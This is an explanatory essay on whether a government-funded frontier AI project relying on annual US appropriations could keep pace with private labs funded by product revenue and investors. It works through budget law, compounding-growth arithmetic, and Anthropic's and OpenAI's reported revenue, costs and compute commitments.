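# Annual government budgets and product revenue as ways of paying for frontier AI computing

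## How legislatures and customers pay for computing

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies build nearly all of them, and a large part of the cost is frontier compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run them. The companies pay with revenue from their products and with money from investors and lenders who expect that revenue to grow. Some researchers want governments to build such models too, either alone or through a joint project that several governments own or direct. A joint project might have nothing to sell, in which case it would depend on money that legislatures approve, often one year at a time.

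In the pessimistic view, an AI project with no product to sell falls behind its private rivals within a few years, because its computing budget grows only as fast as the political process allows while theirs grow as fast as their sales. Judging this view requires knowing how government funding and product revenue each reach chip suppliers.

Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, calls for an AI "telescope", the largest data and computing centre on Earth, where academic scientists could build and study the most powerful systems. He thinks shared university centres costing $10 million to $100 million would fall short by a factor of a hundred or more. He compares the project with the James Webb Space Telescope, whose lifetime cost he puts at around $10 billion, and the Large Hadron Collider at the physics laboratory CERN, which he puts at a similar figure. The AI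 telescope would probably cost more than $100 billion over time, and could cost $1 trillion over one or two decades. Baldi notes that this is less than the combined cost of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and under 3% of the US national debt, then $35 trillion. The debt is an odd comparison, though, because Congress approves spending year by year. Spread evenly over one or two decades, $1 trillion is $50 billion to $100 billion a year, or two to four times the whole 2026 budget of the space agency NASA.

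Baldi thinks only the United States, China and Europe have economies large enough for this project, and security worries might make it purely American. So it makes sense to understand the US budget process first.

### From a law to a purchase

The US Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only under an appropriation, a law that lets a government body spend up to a stated sum for a stated purpose and period. The Constitution does not require a yearly vote, but Congress has customarily appropriated for a single fiscal year since the First Congress, as *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023) explains. The fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September. In each chamber, twelve subcommittees each prepare one bill, hold hearings on it and send it to the full committee. Both chambers must then agree on a text.

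A new programme usually needs another law, called an authorization, before the appropriation. The authorization sets up the programme and may state how much Congress can later provide. The rules of both houses call for this order, according to *A Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. But Congress does not always provide the sum it authorizes. In August 2022 it authorized $81 billion over five years for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research. NSF's research account stood at $7,176.5 million in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026, as Widder (2026) shows in *IMHO*. A new technology directorate grew by 46% over those two years. Because the total was flat, the money for that growth had to come from other work, and NSF's six older research directorates lost 16% of their funding.

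An appropriation gives an agency legal permission to commit the government's money, but the Treasury does not set any cash aside. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, releases this permission in portions, usually by quarter, in a step called apportionment. The agency can then sign a contract with a supplier, which creates an obligation, a binding commitment to pay. The payment, called an outlay, may follow in a later year (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to Budget Authority*, 2022).

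The Antideficiency Act would restrict a federal computing project more than any other law. Unless another law allows it, federal employees may not commit the government to pay before Congress has appropriated the money, or to pay more than Congress appropriated. An agency with one year's funding therefore cannot sign a ten-year lease on a data centre just because it expects Congress to fund the other nine years. GAO's *Antideficiency Act* page lists suspension without pay, dismissal, fines and imprisonment as possible sanctions for violations.

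### How long the money lasts, and how much of a project it covers

One-year money expires if the agency has not obligated it by the end of the fiscal year. Multi-year money has a later fixed deadline, and no-year money stays available until the agency has spent it. Large purchases and buildings typically get multi-year or no-year money. The extra time helps when procurement is slow, but it does not increase the amount available.

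Congress also has some less common tools. With an advance appropriation, it votes this year for money that becomes available in a later year. Contract authority lets an agency sign binding contracts before Congress has provided the cash to pay for them; the Congressional Research Service gives highway and airport construction as examples. Some agencies may also keep the fees they charge and spend them without a new vote, which is the closest government comes to product revenue. The US immigration service does this with its fees for faster processing.

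Congress can provide a project's whole cost at the start, which is called full funding, or pay in yearly instalments that each need a new vote, which is called incremental funding. The main effect of the Pentagon's full funding policy for weapons is to prevent instalments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Procurement*. Under the general rule for federal purchases, set out in OMB's *Appendix J—Principles of Budgeting for Capital Asset Acquisitions* (2025), Congress must have appropriated enough to complete at least a "useful segment" before an agency commits any money. A useful segment is a part worth having even if nobody builds the rest. OMB reports that when agencies have bought in instalments without knowing whether the next one would come, the result has sometimes been poor planning, higher costs or cancellation.

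Full funding also has a drawback, because it puts the whole cost in one year's budget. OMB concedes that such spikes may create a bias against purchases that are otherwise justified. A ship or a telescope causes one spike, but a project that had to stay at the AI frontier would cause a larger one every few years, and full funding for this year's data centre would leave the next one unfunded. OMB also expects an agency to show that no private source could support the function more efficiently, which would be hard when several companies are already building the same kind of system.

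### One budget year, from request to purchase

Congress rarely finishes its twelve annual appropriations bills on time. If an appropriation is not law by 1 October, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps agencies funded, usually at the previous year's rate. A stopgap normally forbids new starts, which are programmes or purchases that had no funding the year before. It can include an exception, called an anomaly, that gives one programme different terms, such as a higher sum. When neither an appropriation nor a stopgap is in force, a funding lapse, or shutdown, begins and most of the affected work must stop. Congress passed at least one stopgap in all but three of the 49 fiscal years from 1977 to 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025). Since fiscal 1998, agencies have operated under stopgaps for an average of 118 days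 before Congress completed the year's appropriations.

Fiscal 2027 is an example of how the steps add up. Planning starts about 18 months before a fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process Timeline* (2025). OMB's *Section 25—Summary of Requirements* (2025) gives the deadlines for autumn 2025 and the planned February date, and the cover of NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) gives the April date. For the steps in Congress, the dates up to 1 October come from Smith's *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026), the November entry from McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026), and the last two entries from Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026).

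| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Agencies begin planning for fiscal 2027 |
| 8 September 2025 | Agencies send their first requests to OMB |
| Late November 2025 | OMB tells agencies what it has approved ("passback") |
| 2 February 2026 | Planned date for the President's budget to reach Congress |
| 3 April 2026 | Date of NSF's request to Congress |
| May 2026 | House Appropriations Committee approves the bill that covers science agencies |
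| 1 September 2026 | Congress clears a stopgap; none of the 12 regular bills has passed both chambers |
| 1 October 2026 | Fiscal 2027 begins, on stopgap money |
| Mid-November 2026 | Senate appropriators propose sums for NSF and for NASA science |
| 11 December 2026 | The stopgap runs out |
| February or March 2027 | Likely end of a further stopgap |

If everything had gone to plan, an agency would have waited almost thirteen months from its first request until it could commit the money. A stopgap of average length stretches the wait to about sixteen and a half months. The White House has suggested that the next stopgap run to 31 March 2027. In that case, a computing programme first requested in September 2025 would wait nearly nineteen months, unless it received an anomaly or could draw on money left from earlier years. Apportionment and contracting would come after that. The agency would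 also have fixed the size of its request long before it knew which chips would be on sale or what they would cost.

A funding lapse adds further delay. One in 2025 lasted 43 days, and parts of the government went through two more in the first four months of 2026. Congress can provide extra money in the middle of a year through supplemental appropriations, but it now mostly reserves them for natural disasters and urgent military operations, according to Saturno and Lynch.

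A stopgap hurts programmes whose budgets were due to grow and protects those facing cuts. The current one keeps NASA at its 2026 level of $24.4 billion, well above the $18.8 billion that the administration requested. The Space Force, which the administration wants to take from $32 billion to $71 billion in a single year, has to wait for its increase, as Smith notes. A frontier AI project would need to grow every year, so a stopgap would hold it back too.

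### How a company pays

A company that develops AI models, usually called a lab, takes in revenue throughout the year instead of waiting for an annual government budget. Customers pay for subscriptions, and businesses pay each time their own software uses a model. Labs whose sales change quickly often quote run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year, such as one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The lab has to cover the cost of serving users from its revenue, since every answer takes chip time and electricity. This cost rises with use, but so does revenue from paying customers. The remainder can go towards salaries and research computing, meaning the experiments and training runs behind the next model. The lab has to pay for these before that model has earned anything.

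Cash flow is the money that comes in during a period minus the money that goes out. Analysts often look at free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus spending on equipment and buildings. When free cash flow is negative, a lab must draw on savings or find outside money.

In an invented example, a lab sells $10 billion of services in a year. It spends $4 billion on serving users and $1 billion on salaries and other costs, which leaves $5 billion for research computing. It wants to rent $9 billion of research computing, so investors provide the other $4 billion. The next year, sales and serving costs triple, while salaries and other costs double. The lab now has $16 billion of its $30 billion in revenue left for research computing. With another $4 billion from investors, it can rent $20 billion of research computing, more than twice as much as the year before, without needing a legislature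 to approve the increase.

The lab can raise the outside money by selling new shares, which give investors part of the company in return for cash that the lab never has to repay. The price depends on what investors expect the lab to earn later, so growing sales raise it. If they value the invented lab at 20 times its first-year revenue, or $200 billion, it can raise the missing $4 billion by selling about 2% of itself. If the lab borrows instead, its ownership doesn't change, but it must pay interest and repay the loan even if sales fall. Under a long cloud lease, a cloud company finances the buildings and chips, and the lab rents them over several years. This is a large risk for the cloud company, so it often asks for a non-cancellable commitment, a contract that requires the lab to pay for the computing it reserved whether or not it uses it.

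All of this can reverse. Suppose the lab has committed to the $20 billion of computing, expecting sales to triple, but they grow by only half, to $15 billion. After spending $6 billion on serving users and $2 billion on other costs, it has $7 billion left and needs $13 billion from outside, just when investors have the most reason to value its shares lower. If they valued the company at 10 times revenue, it would have to sell almost 9% of itself to get through one year.

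The biggest legal difference between a lab and a US agency is that a lab can sign a contract for computing that it plans to pay for from future sales. An agency that signed a similar contract before Congress had appropriated the money would violate the Antideficiency Act, unless it had special authority.

A project with no customers saves the cost of serving them. In the invented example, the project could match the lab's second-year research computing for $20 billion plus salaries, while the lab spends $34 billion in total. The saving disappears if the project gives the public free use of its models, because each new user adds to the cost and brings in no revenue.

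### The argument in four premises

The claim that a project without a product must fall behind rests on four premises:

1. Staying at the frontier requires spending that multiplies within a few years.
2. Product revenue can grow that fast, and it attracts capital.
3. Voted budgets cannot grow that fast or that reliably.
4. The project must keep pace with private rivals.

Baldi argues for a public project. He writes that each generation of GPT seems to cost ten times as much as the last, and he repeats a rumour that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost over $100 million to train. Companies serve and sell their models in ways that help sustain and speed up their research. The first challenge he names for a public project is building enough political consensus to fund it for the long term, given a divided Congress and a large national debt, and international consensus would be even harder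 to build. He also notes that the project, unlike the Webb telescope or the collider, would put academic scientists in direct competition with industry.

None of the project's obstacles seems insurmountable to him, and he expects the public to be much easier to persuade to support AI safety than another particle accelerator. He leaves open whether the consortium should sell some of what it builds to help pay for the research. If it did, it would have a product, and the argument would only partly apply to it.

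Each premise could be false on its own, with different consequences. If better chips and methods delivered the same progress for a steady sum, an ordinary science budget might be enough. If spending has to multiply but sales stall, voted budgets still fall short of what frontier computing requires, but private companies run short too, so the gap between them stops widening. The premise about voted budgets is probably the easiest to check against history, because legislatures have funded many large programmes and the sums are public. Its "cannot" is too strong if taken literally, since Congress can double an appropriation whenever it has the votes. The record can only show how often legislatures have made such increases and how long they sustained them.

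Whether the project must keep pace depends on its purpose. Researchers who study how models fail could do useful work on systems one generation old, at about a tenth of the training cost if Baldi's tenfold rule holds. Baldi wants scientists to build the most powerful systems, so the project he proposes would have to keep up.

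## The arithmetic of keeping pace with private spending

A simple formula gives the rate at which a public project falls behind when its budget grows more slowly than private labs' spending. Let s be the project's starting share of a rival's spending, g the factor by which the rival's spending multiplies each year, and b the same factor for the public budget. After t years:

share = s × (b/g)^t

Suppose the project starts at parity (s = 1), the rival doubles its spending every year (g = 2) and the legislature raises the project's budget by 10% a year (b = 1.1). The project then has 55% of its rival's budget after one year, 30% after two and 17% after three. The assumed 10% is higher than the recent growth of NSF's research account, which had the same budget in 2026 as in 2024. The project's budget would have to grow by 59% a year to be half its rival's after three years.

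If a stopgap freezes the budget for six months, the rival's spending grows by a factor of about 1.4 (the square root of 2) in that time, and the project's share drops from 17% to 12%. Most of that drop would have happened without the freeze, because a budget growing 10% a year gains only about 5% in six months. A freeze does far more damage to a project whose legislature had agreed to double its budget every year. That project would have kept pace, so the freeze causes the entire 1.4-fold drop in its share, and the project stays behind unless a later raise makes up the difference.

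A legislature could avoid yearly votes by funding three years at once. If the first year costs 1 unit, the second costs 2 and the third 4, so the legislature has to approve seven times the first year's cost.

### How fast the labs' spending has grown

Computing spending at the leading labs is more than doubling each year. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI computing, estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

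The growth has been uneven from year to year. Press reports collected in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) put Anthropic's cloud bill at $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. The bill grew almost sixfold in 2024 and 2.7-fold in 2025. Epoch AI allows for an error of about 20% either way in these reports. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, draws on company accounts and reports $18.8 billion of computing and infrastructure costs in the first nine months of 2026, 4.3 times as much as in the same months of 2025. OpenAI's reported cloud bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, and the company has committed to spend about $50 billion in 2026.

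The table applies these growth rates to the same case and adds the big cloud companies, whose capital spending grows by about 70% a year according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In every row, the project starts at parity and its budget grows by 10% a year. The exception is the freeze column, which assumes the project had been keeping pace.

| Rival's yearly growth | Share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Loss from a six-month freeze | Three-year vote, in first-year costs |
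|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times (big cloud companies) | 65% | 42% | 27% | factor of 1.3 | 5.6 |
| 2 times (illustration) | 55% | 30% | 17% | factor of 1.4 | 7 |
| 3 times (OpenAI) | 37% | 13% | 5% | factor of 1.7 | 13 |
| 4 times (Anthropic) | 28% | 8% | 2% | factor of 2 | 21 |

Even if a legislature doubled a public project's budget every year, the project would be down to 30% of its rival's spending after three years if the rival tripled its spending annually. But the bottom two rows are poor forecasts, because the labs reached these growth rates from a small base. Three more years of tripling would take OpenAI from $50 billion a year to $1.35 trillion in 2029. The rows show what would have happened to a public project that started alongside these labs in 2023, and what would happen to a new one for as long as the growth lasts.

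### Spending and computing power

Computing power grows faster than spending because chips improve. Epoch AI measures it in H100 equivalents: it takes the number of simple 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second on paper and divides by the figure for Nvidia's H100, a chip that labs have used widely since 2023. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. From Nvidia's sales, Epoch AI worked out which chips that power was probably running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the results as 103,000 H100 equivalents, then 386,000, then about 1.7 million. So in 2025 OpenAI's cloud bill grew 2.4-fold, its power about threefold and its computing more than fourfold. (The bill is a total for the year and the other two are year-end readings, so the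 match is rough.)

The 90% interval for the last figure runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from the cloud bill and rental prices gave 1.64 million, which is close to that figure.

A fixed purchase of chips can quickly fall behind private computing, as one proposal for a public project shows. In 2024, as a new European Commission prepared to take office, Reddel and Pataki estimated in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that a European institute would probably need 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to compete with the leading companies by 2026. Each superchip has two processors, which Epoch AI rates at about 2.5 H100s apiece, so the purchase would equal about 1 million H100s. That would have been 58% of OpenAI's estimated computing at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's computing to roughly quadruple again in 2026, and the same purchase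 would then equal less than 15% of it. Reddel and Pataki warned that catching up would cost more the longer Europe waited. They also wanted the institute to sell some of its work.

Because chips last for several years, a project with a slow-growing budget falls behind more slowly in computing than in spending. In the doubling case, the project's purchases in the fourth year are 17% of its rival's, but its stock of chips after four years is 31% of its rival's by cost, if neither side has retired any. Adjusting for improvements in chips lowers that to about 26%, because a larger share of the rival's chips are recent.

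Chip sales limit how fast all buyers' combined computing power can grow. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before the next generation of chips. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) summarises an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That period includes the 2023 surge, which probably explains part of the difference. Chips' rated computing power is an imperfect measure of useful work. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, for example, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

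The largest training runs have grown faster than chip sales. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Epoch AI estimates four- to fivefold annual growth for the largest language models, though it has little data on closed models after early 2025. It also finds that chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. These figures imply that the cost of the largest training run grows three- to fourfold a year. Baldi's rule of a tenfold increase per generation gives about the same pace if a generation lasts two years. The cost of acquiring a leading AI supercomputer has risen more slowly, doubling every 13 months, according to Epoch AI, while performance doubled every nine months.

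### Cheaper computing

Lower computing prices don't help the project catch up with its rival if both pay them. If chips halve in price, each can buy twice as many, and the ratio between them stays the same.

Falling prices matter a great deal if the project's goal is a fixed level of capability. Researchers measure the decline by picking a benchmark score and tracking what it costs to run a model that reaches it. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that this cost falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a set of experiments that costs $1 million in model use today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two.

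How fast prices fall depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) quotes an earlier Epoch AI finding of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also quotes a study that found declines of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another. Even the lowest of these rates would let a project with a flat budget do three times as much work each year as the year before, at the same level of capability. However, these rates all apply to the price of running existing models and are of little use for estimating the cost of developing one.

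A project that can accept last year's capabilities may not need to develop its own model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. So the formula applies only to a project that has to compete at the frontier.

### A project with no customers

Since a project without customers doesn't pay to serve them, the fair comparison is with a lab's research computing alone.

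Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, and that research took a larger share in 2024. For Anthropic, it estimates $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for serving in 2025, which puts research at about 60% of the total. The research figure comes from a press report of what Anthropic spent on training. Epoch AI inferred the serving figure from reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, and it calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative.

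Two Chinese labs published detailed, audited-style figures when they went public, and they spent a higher share of their computing budgets on research. Minimax spent $142 million on research computing and $38 million on serving users in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on research computing and $9 million on serving in the first half of that year. Both labs had very little revenue, so they had few users to serve.

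If half of a rival's computing goes to research, a public project needs only half the money to match that research. This doubles the project's share in every year of the model. If its budget grows 10% a year, after three years the project has 33% of the research budget of a rival that doubles its spending annually, or 10% if the rival triples it. The advantage comes only once, while the difference in growth compounds. The saving delays the decline in the project's share by about 14 months against a doubling rival, eight months against a tripling one and six against one that quadruples.

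The saving could grow if labs devote a growing share of their computing to customers. If a lab triples its total spending while the research share falls from 60% to 50%, its research spending grows by a factor of only 2.5, and the project falls behind a little more slowly. OpenAI's split moved in this direction between 2024 and 2025, though one change at one lab is weak evidence of a trend. But a lab can move chips from serving customers to research if it decides that a better model is worth the lost sales, whereas the project has no such chips to move.

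### Paying for several years at once

In theory, a single large appropriation can keep a project level with its rivals for several years. If costs grow by a factor of g each year, funding n years requires (g^n − 1)/(g − 1) times the first year's cost. This total rises steeply with both g and n.

If half of OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026 goes to research, matching that half would cost $25 billion in the first year. If the cost triples each year, the total reaches $325 billion after three years and $1 trillion after four. Baldi's upper figure is also $1 trillion, but he meant it to last one or two decades.

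The legislature also has to guess the growth rate in advance. Suppose it expects the rival's spending to double each year and votes a total of seven units for three years, but the spending triples each year instead. Matching the rival costs one unit in the first year and three in the second, which leaves three units for a third year that costs nine.

The project could instead spend everything at the start. Buying seven units of chips would put it far ahead of a rival that had bought one. If chips improved by 30% a year and the rival doubled its spending each year, the project would still have more computing at the end of the second year, but only about two-thirds as much as the rival by the end of the third. For a project with a short, definite task, two years in the lead might be worth more than three years of parity. But the project would need suppliers able to deliver that much at once,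 and its chips would be ageing when it next asked for money.

Building requires even more of the money up front than renting does. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that price, building the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would cost about $72 billion, or $36 billion for the half used for research. OpenAI forecasts capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts for 2027. Building twelve gigawatts would cost about $456 billion.

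### When private growth slows

Private spending can't keep tripling forever, which limits the model more than any other objection does. OpenAI and Anthropic could outgrow the chip industry because they started with a small part of its output. Epoch AI estimates that they used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. If their computing quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20% share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the chip industry does.

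To keep quadrupling even then, the whole industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. AI capital spending in 2026 is already on track to reach almost 1% of world output.

Sales show no such ceiling yet. Josh You and Bye (2026) calculate in *An update on AI's most important number* that the combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. They note that, by naive extrapolation, revenue tripling every year would match the present world economy in about six years, so either growth slows before then or AI will have reshaped the economy. Borrowing didn't look like the immediate obstacle in August 2026 either. Epoch AI's *Will financing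 bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) counted nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres and chips that month.

When private spending growth slows, the project's spending keeps falling relative to a lab's until the lab's growth rate drops to that of the public budget. You and Bye describe a normal path for a maturing company, on which yearly revenue growth falls from threefold to twofold, then to 50%, and then to 20% or 30%. Suppose a lab's computing spending followed that path, with 25% growth in the fourth year, and then grew by 10% a year like the public budget. A project that began at parity would have 37% of the lab's spending after one year, 20% after two, 15% after three, and 13% from the fourth year on. Even with the ratio steady, the dollar gap would keep growing by 10% a year.

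To return to parity from 13%, the project would have to double its budget every year for almost three and a half years while the lab grew by only 10% a year. A government could instead start its project after the slowdown, when an ordinary budget increase would be enough to keep pace. But a first year at parity would then cost about 11 times as much as four years earlier.

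## What the labs' accounts and the 2026 market fall show

Anthropic's accounts are the best available test of whether sales pay for frontier compute. The company had to publish them before its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. It released the prospectus, the document US law requires for such a sale, on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter figures on 2 November.

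### Anthropic's sales and costs

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, the company took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, or about two dollars of revenue for each dollar spent on computing. In the last quarter of 2025, it took in less than 70 cents for each dollar spent on computing.

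Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). Because Anthropic rents most of its computing, it spent only $482 million on equipment and buildings, which left free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. The prospectus also shows an $80.7 billion net loss, but $72.4 billion of that is an accounting charge that Anthropic had to record because notes it had issued, which convert into shares, became more valuable. The operating loss was $693 million, including non-cash costs such as paying staff in shares.

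Anthropic's revenue rose 47% to $17.0 billion in the third quarter, after rising 144% in the second, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Computing costs rose faster, to nearly $10 billion on Epoch AI's figure, so the company took in only about $1.70 for each dollar it spent on computing. It went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company blamed the loss on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme and $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing under its multi-year contracts.

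Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the slowdown came mainly from a temporary decline in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. Price cuts and contractual discounts also reduced the quarter's revenue growth by about $600 million. He expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. If he is right about the models, a lab's sales can suffer within months of its models losing ground, so the revenue that pays for staying at the frontier also depends on being there.

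By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion. The $10 billion difference is consistent with its operating losses of about $12 billion from the start of 2024 to September 2026, since some of those costs used no cash. Most of the money was recent. Anthropic held $20.3 billion at the end of 2025 and $122 billion six months later. Free cash flow accounted for only $3.45 billion of the increase, so about $98 billion must have come from outside the company.

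In 2026, then, customers paid for nearly all the computing Anthropic used, while investors supplied a reserve for computing it had promised to buy later.

### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Press reports put the total for these promises anywhere from $518 billion to just over $900 billion, because reporters worked from four versions of the same document and added up different things. The lowest total is in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), which relays Reuters reporting on a confidential draft. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) both used the October prospectus, as Tully did. The two highest totals are in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) and *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments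 Stretch to 2045* (2026).

| Total | Version | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Draft, September | Minimum expected spending with six partners over a decade | Dina |
| $542–567 billion | Prospectus, 26 October | $417 billion of deals lasting one to 20 years, plus $125–150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031 | Forlini |
| $630 billion | Prospectus, 26 October | Seven contracts for computing services and equipment leases | Tully |
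| Up to $750 billion | Prospectus, 26 October | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus chip leases | Kahn |
| $895.4 billion | First amendment, 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September and leases that had not started | EconoTimes |
| $900.9 billion | Second amendment, 10 November | Purchase and lease commitments, updated | EconoTimes |

Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion, based on the October prospectus. Anthropic gave no total until November, so the $895.4 billion and $900.9 billion figures are the ones to use. Both exclude computing contracts with no fixed price, on which Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion.

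Some of the increase came from new commitments. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud rose from $111.1 billion in the September draft to $121.3 billion in early November. The value of its deals with Elon Musk's companies xAI and SpaceX rose from a maximum of $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion. Around the end of September, Anthropic also began signing leases for data centres that partners will run for it alone, with rent totalling $125.2 billion over five years.

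Anthropic could still get out of some of these commitments, but 70% to 80% of the total was firm on all three counts. Tully classes 70% of the contracts he counted, or $441 billion, as non-cancellable. In the September draft, about 80% of the $518 billion was either non-cancellable or payable regardless of how much Anthropic used. Of the $895.4 billion, about $214 billion came with termination rights or unmet conditions, which leaves 76%, or $682 billion, firm.

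In June 2026, Anthropic's customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, according to Kahn, which is little more than 1% of what Anthropic has promised its suppliers. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that buying too little capacity sends customers to competitors, while buying too much leaves the company unable to pay. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which he expects it to exceed nine times out of ten. The $5.0 billion of short-notice computing in the third quarter was probably a result of that caution.

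The Antideficiency Act rules out such a bet for a US agency living on annual appropriations.

### OpenAI, and who paid for what

OpenAI has not had to publish accounts like these, so its figures come from press reports of what it told investors. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had $13.1 billion of revenue in 2025 and negative cash flow of $8 billion. It therefore spent about $21 billion. Its cloud bill was $16.3 billion, more than its revenue.

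For the first half of 2025, the technology news site The Information reported revenue of $4.3 billion and an operating loss of $7.8 billion, which implies costs of $12.1 billion. The operating loss was much larger than the cash burn because it included share-based pay and other costs that used no cash at the time.

OpenAI has also kept raising its forecasts of how much cash it will burn. In September 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI expected to burn $115 billion through 2029, $80 billion more than it had previously forecast. For 2026 alone, the forecast rose by $10 billion to more than $17 billion. OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in 2025, but strong sales did not reduce its need for investors and probably made it easier to plan bigger losses.

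The table divides each company's costs into the part that sales covered and the remainder. Investors funded the remainder, except for some staff costs, which the companies paid in shares.

| Company and period | Revenue | Costs | Covered by sales | Left for investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $0.4 billion | $3.4 billion | 11% | 89% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $12.7 billion | 36% | 64% |
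| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion | 96% | 4% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | 97% | 3% |
| OpenAI, first half of 2025 | $4.3 billion | $12.1 billion | 36% | 64% |
| OpenAI, 2025, cash only | $13.1 billion | $21.1 billion | 62% | 38% |

The Anthropic figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the draft that Dina describes. The 2024 revenue is approximate because the draft gives only the 2025 total and the twelvefold growth rate.

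Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion on computing in 2024, six times its revenue. Investors paid for the steep early growth in its spending, and sales took over within about two years. A public project in its first years would therefore be competing with venture capital, which a large enough appropriation could match. Keeping up would be harder later, once the lab's customers were paying for its computing.

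### Alphabet and Meta

Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, make most of their money from advertising, so they can pay for frontier AI without selling AI products. According to their annual results, Alphabet's operations generated $164.7 billion of cash in 2025 and Meta's generated $115.8 billion. Alphabet spent $91.4 billion on equipment and buildings that year, and Meta spent $72.2 billion. Data centres and servers were the largest part of this spending, though not all of it went on AI.

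Meta's case weakens the claim that an AI project needs an AI product. Its older business paid for its AI research, much as taxes would pay for a public project. The decisions are made very differently, though, because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and can double the AI budget without anyone's approval. Meta also expects the work to earn money eventually, partly by making its advertising more effective.

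An older business can also reach the limit of what its operations can fund. In early 2026, Alphabet planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion on equipment and buildings that year, more than the cash its operations generated in 2025. Meta planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion, about as much as its operations generated. By June, Google was planning to raise $80 billion from outside for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). If one of the world's most profitable companies needs outside money after doubling its spending once, a government would struggle to find the same sums by trimming other programmes.

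### Revenue as evidence for investors

One reading of these accounts is that a fast-growing lab's revenue may matter more for attracting capital than for paying its bills.

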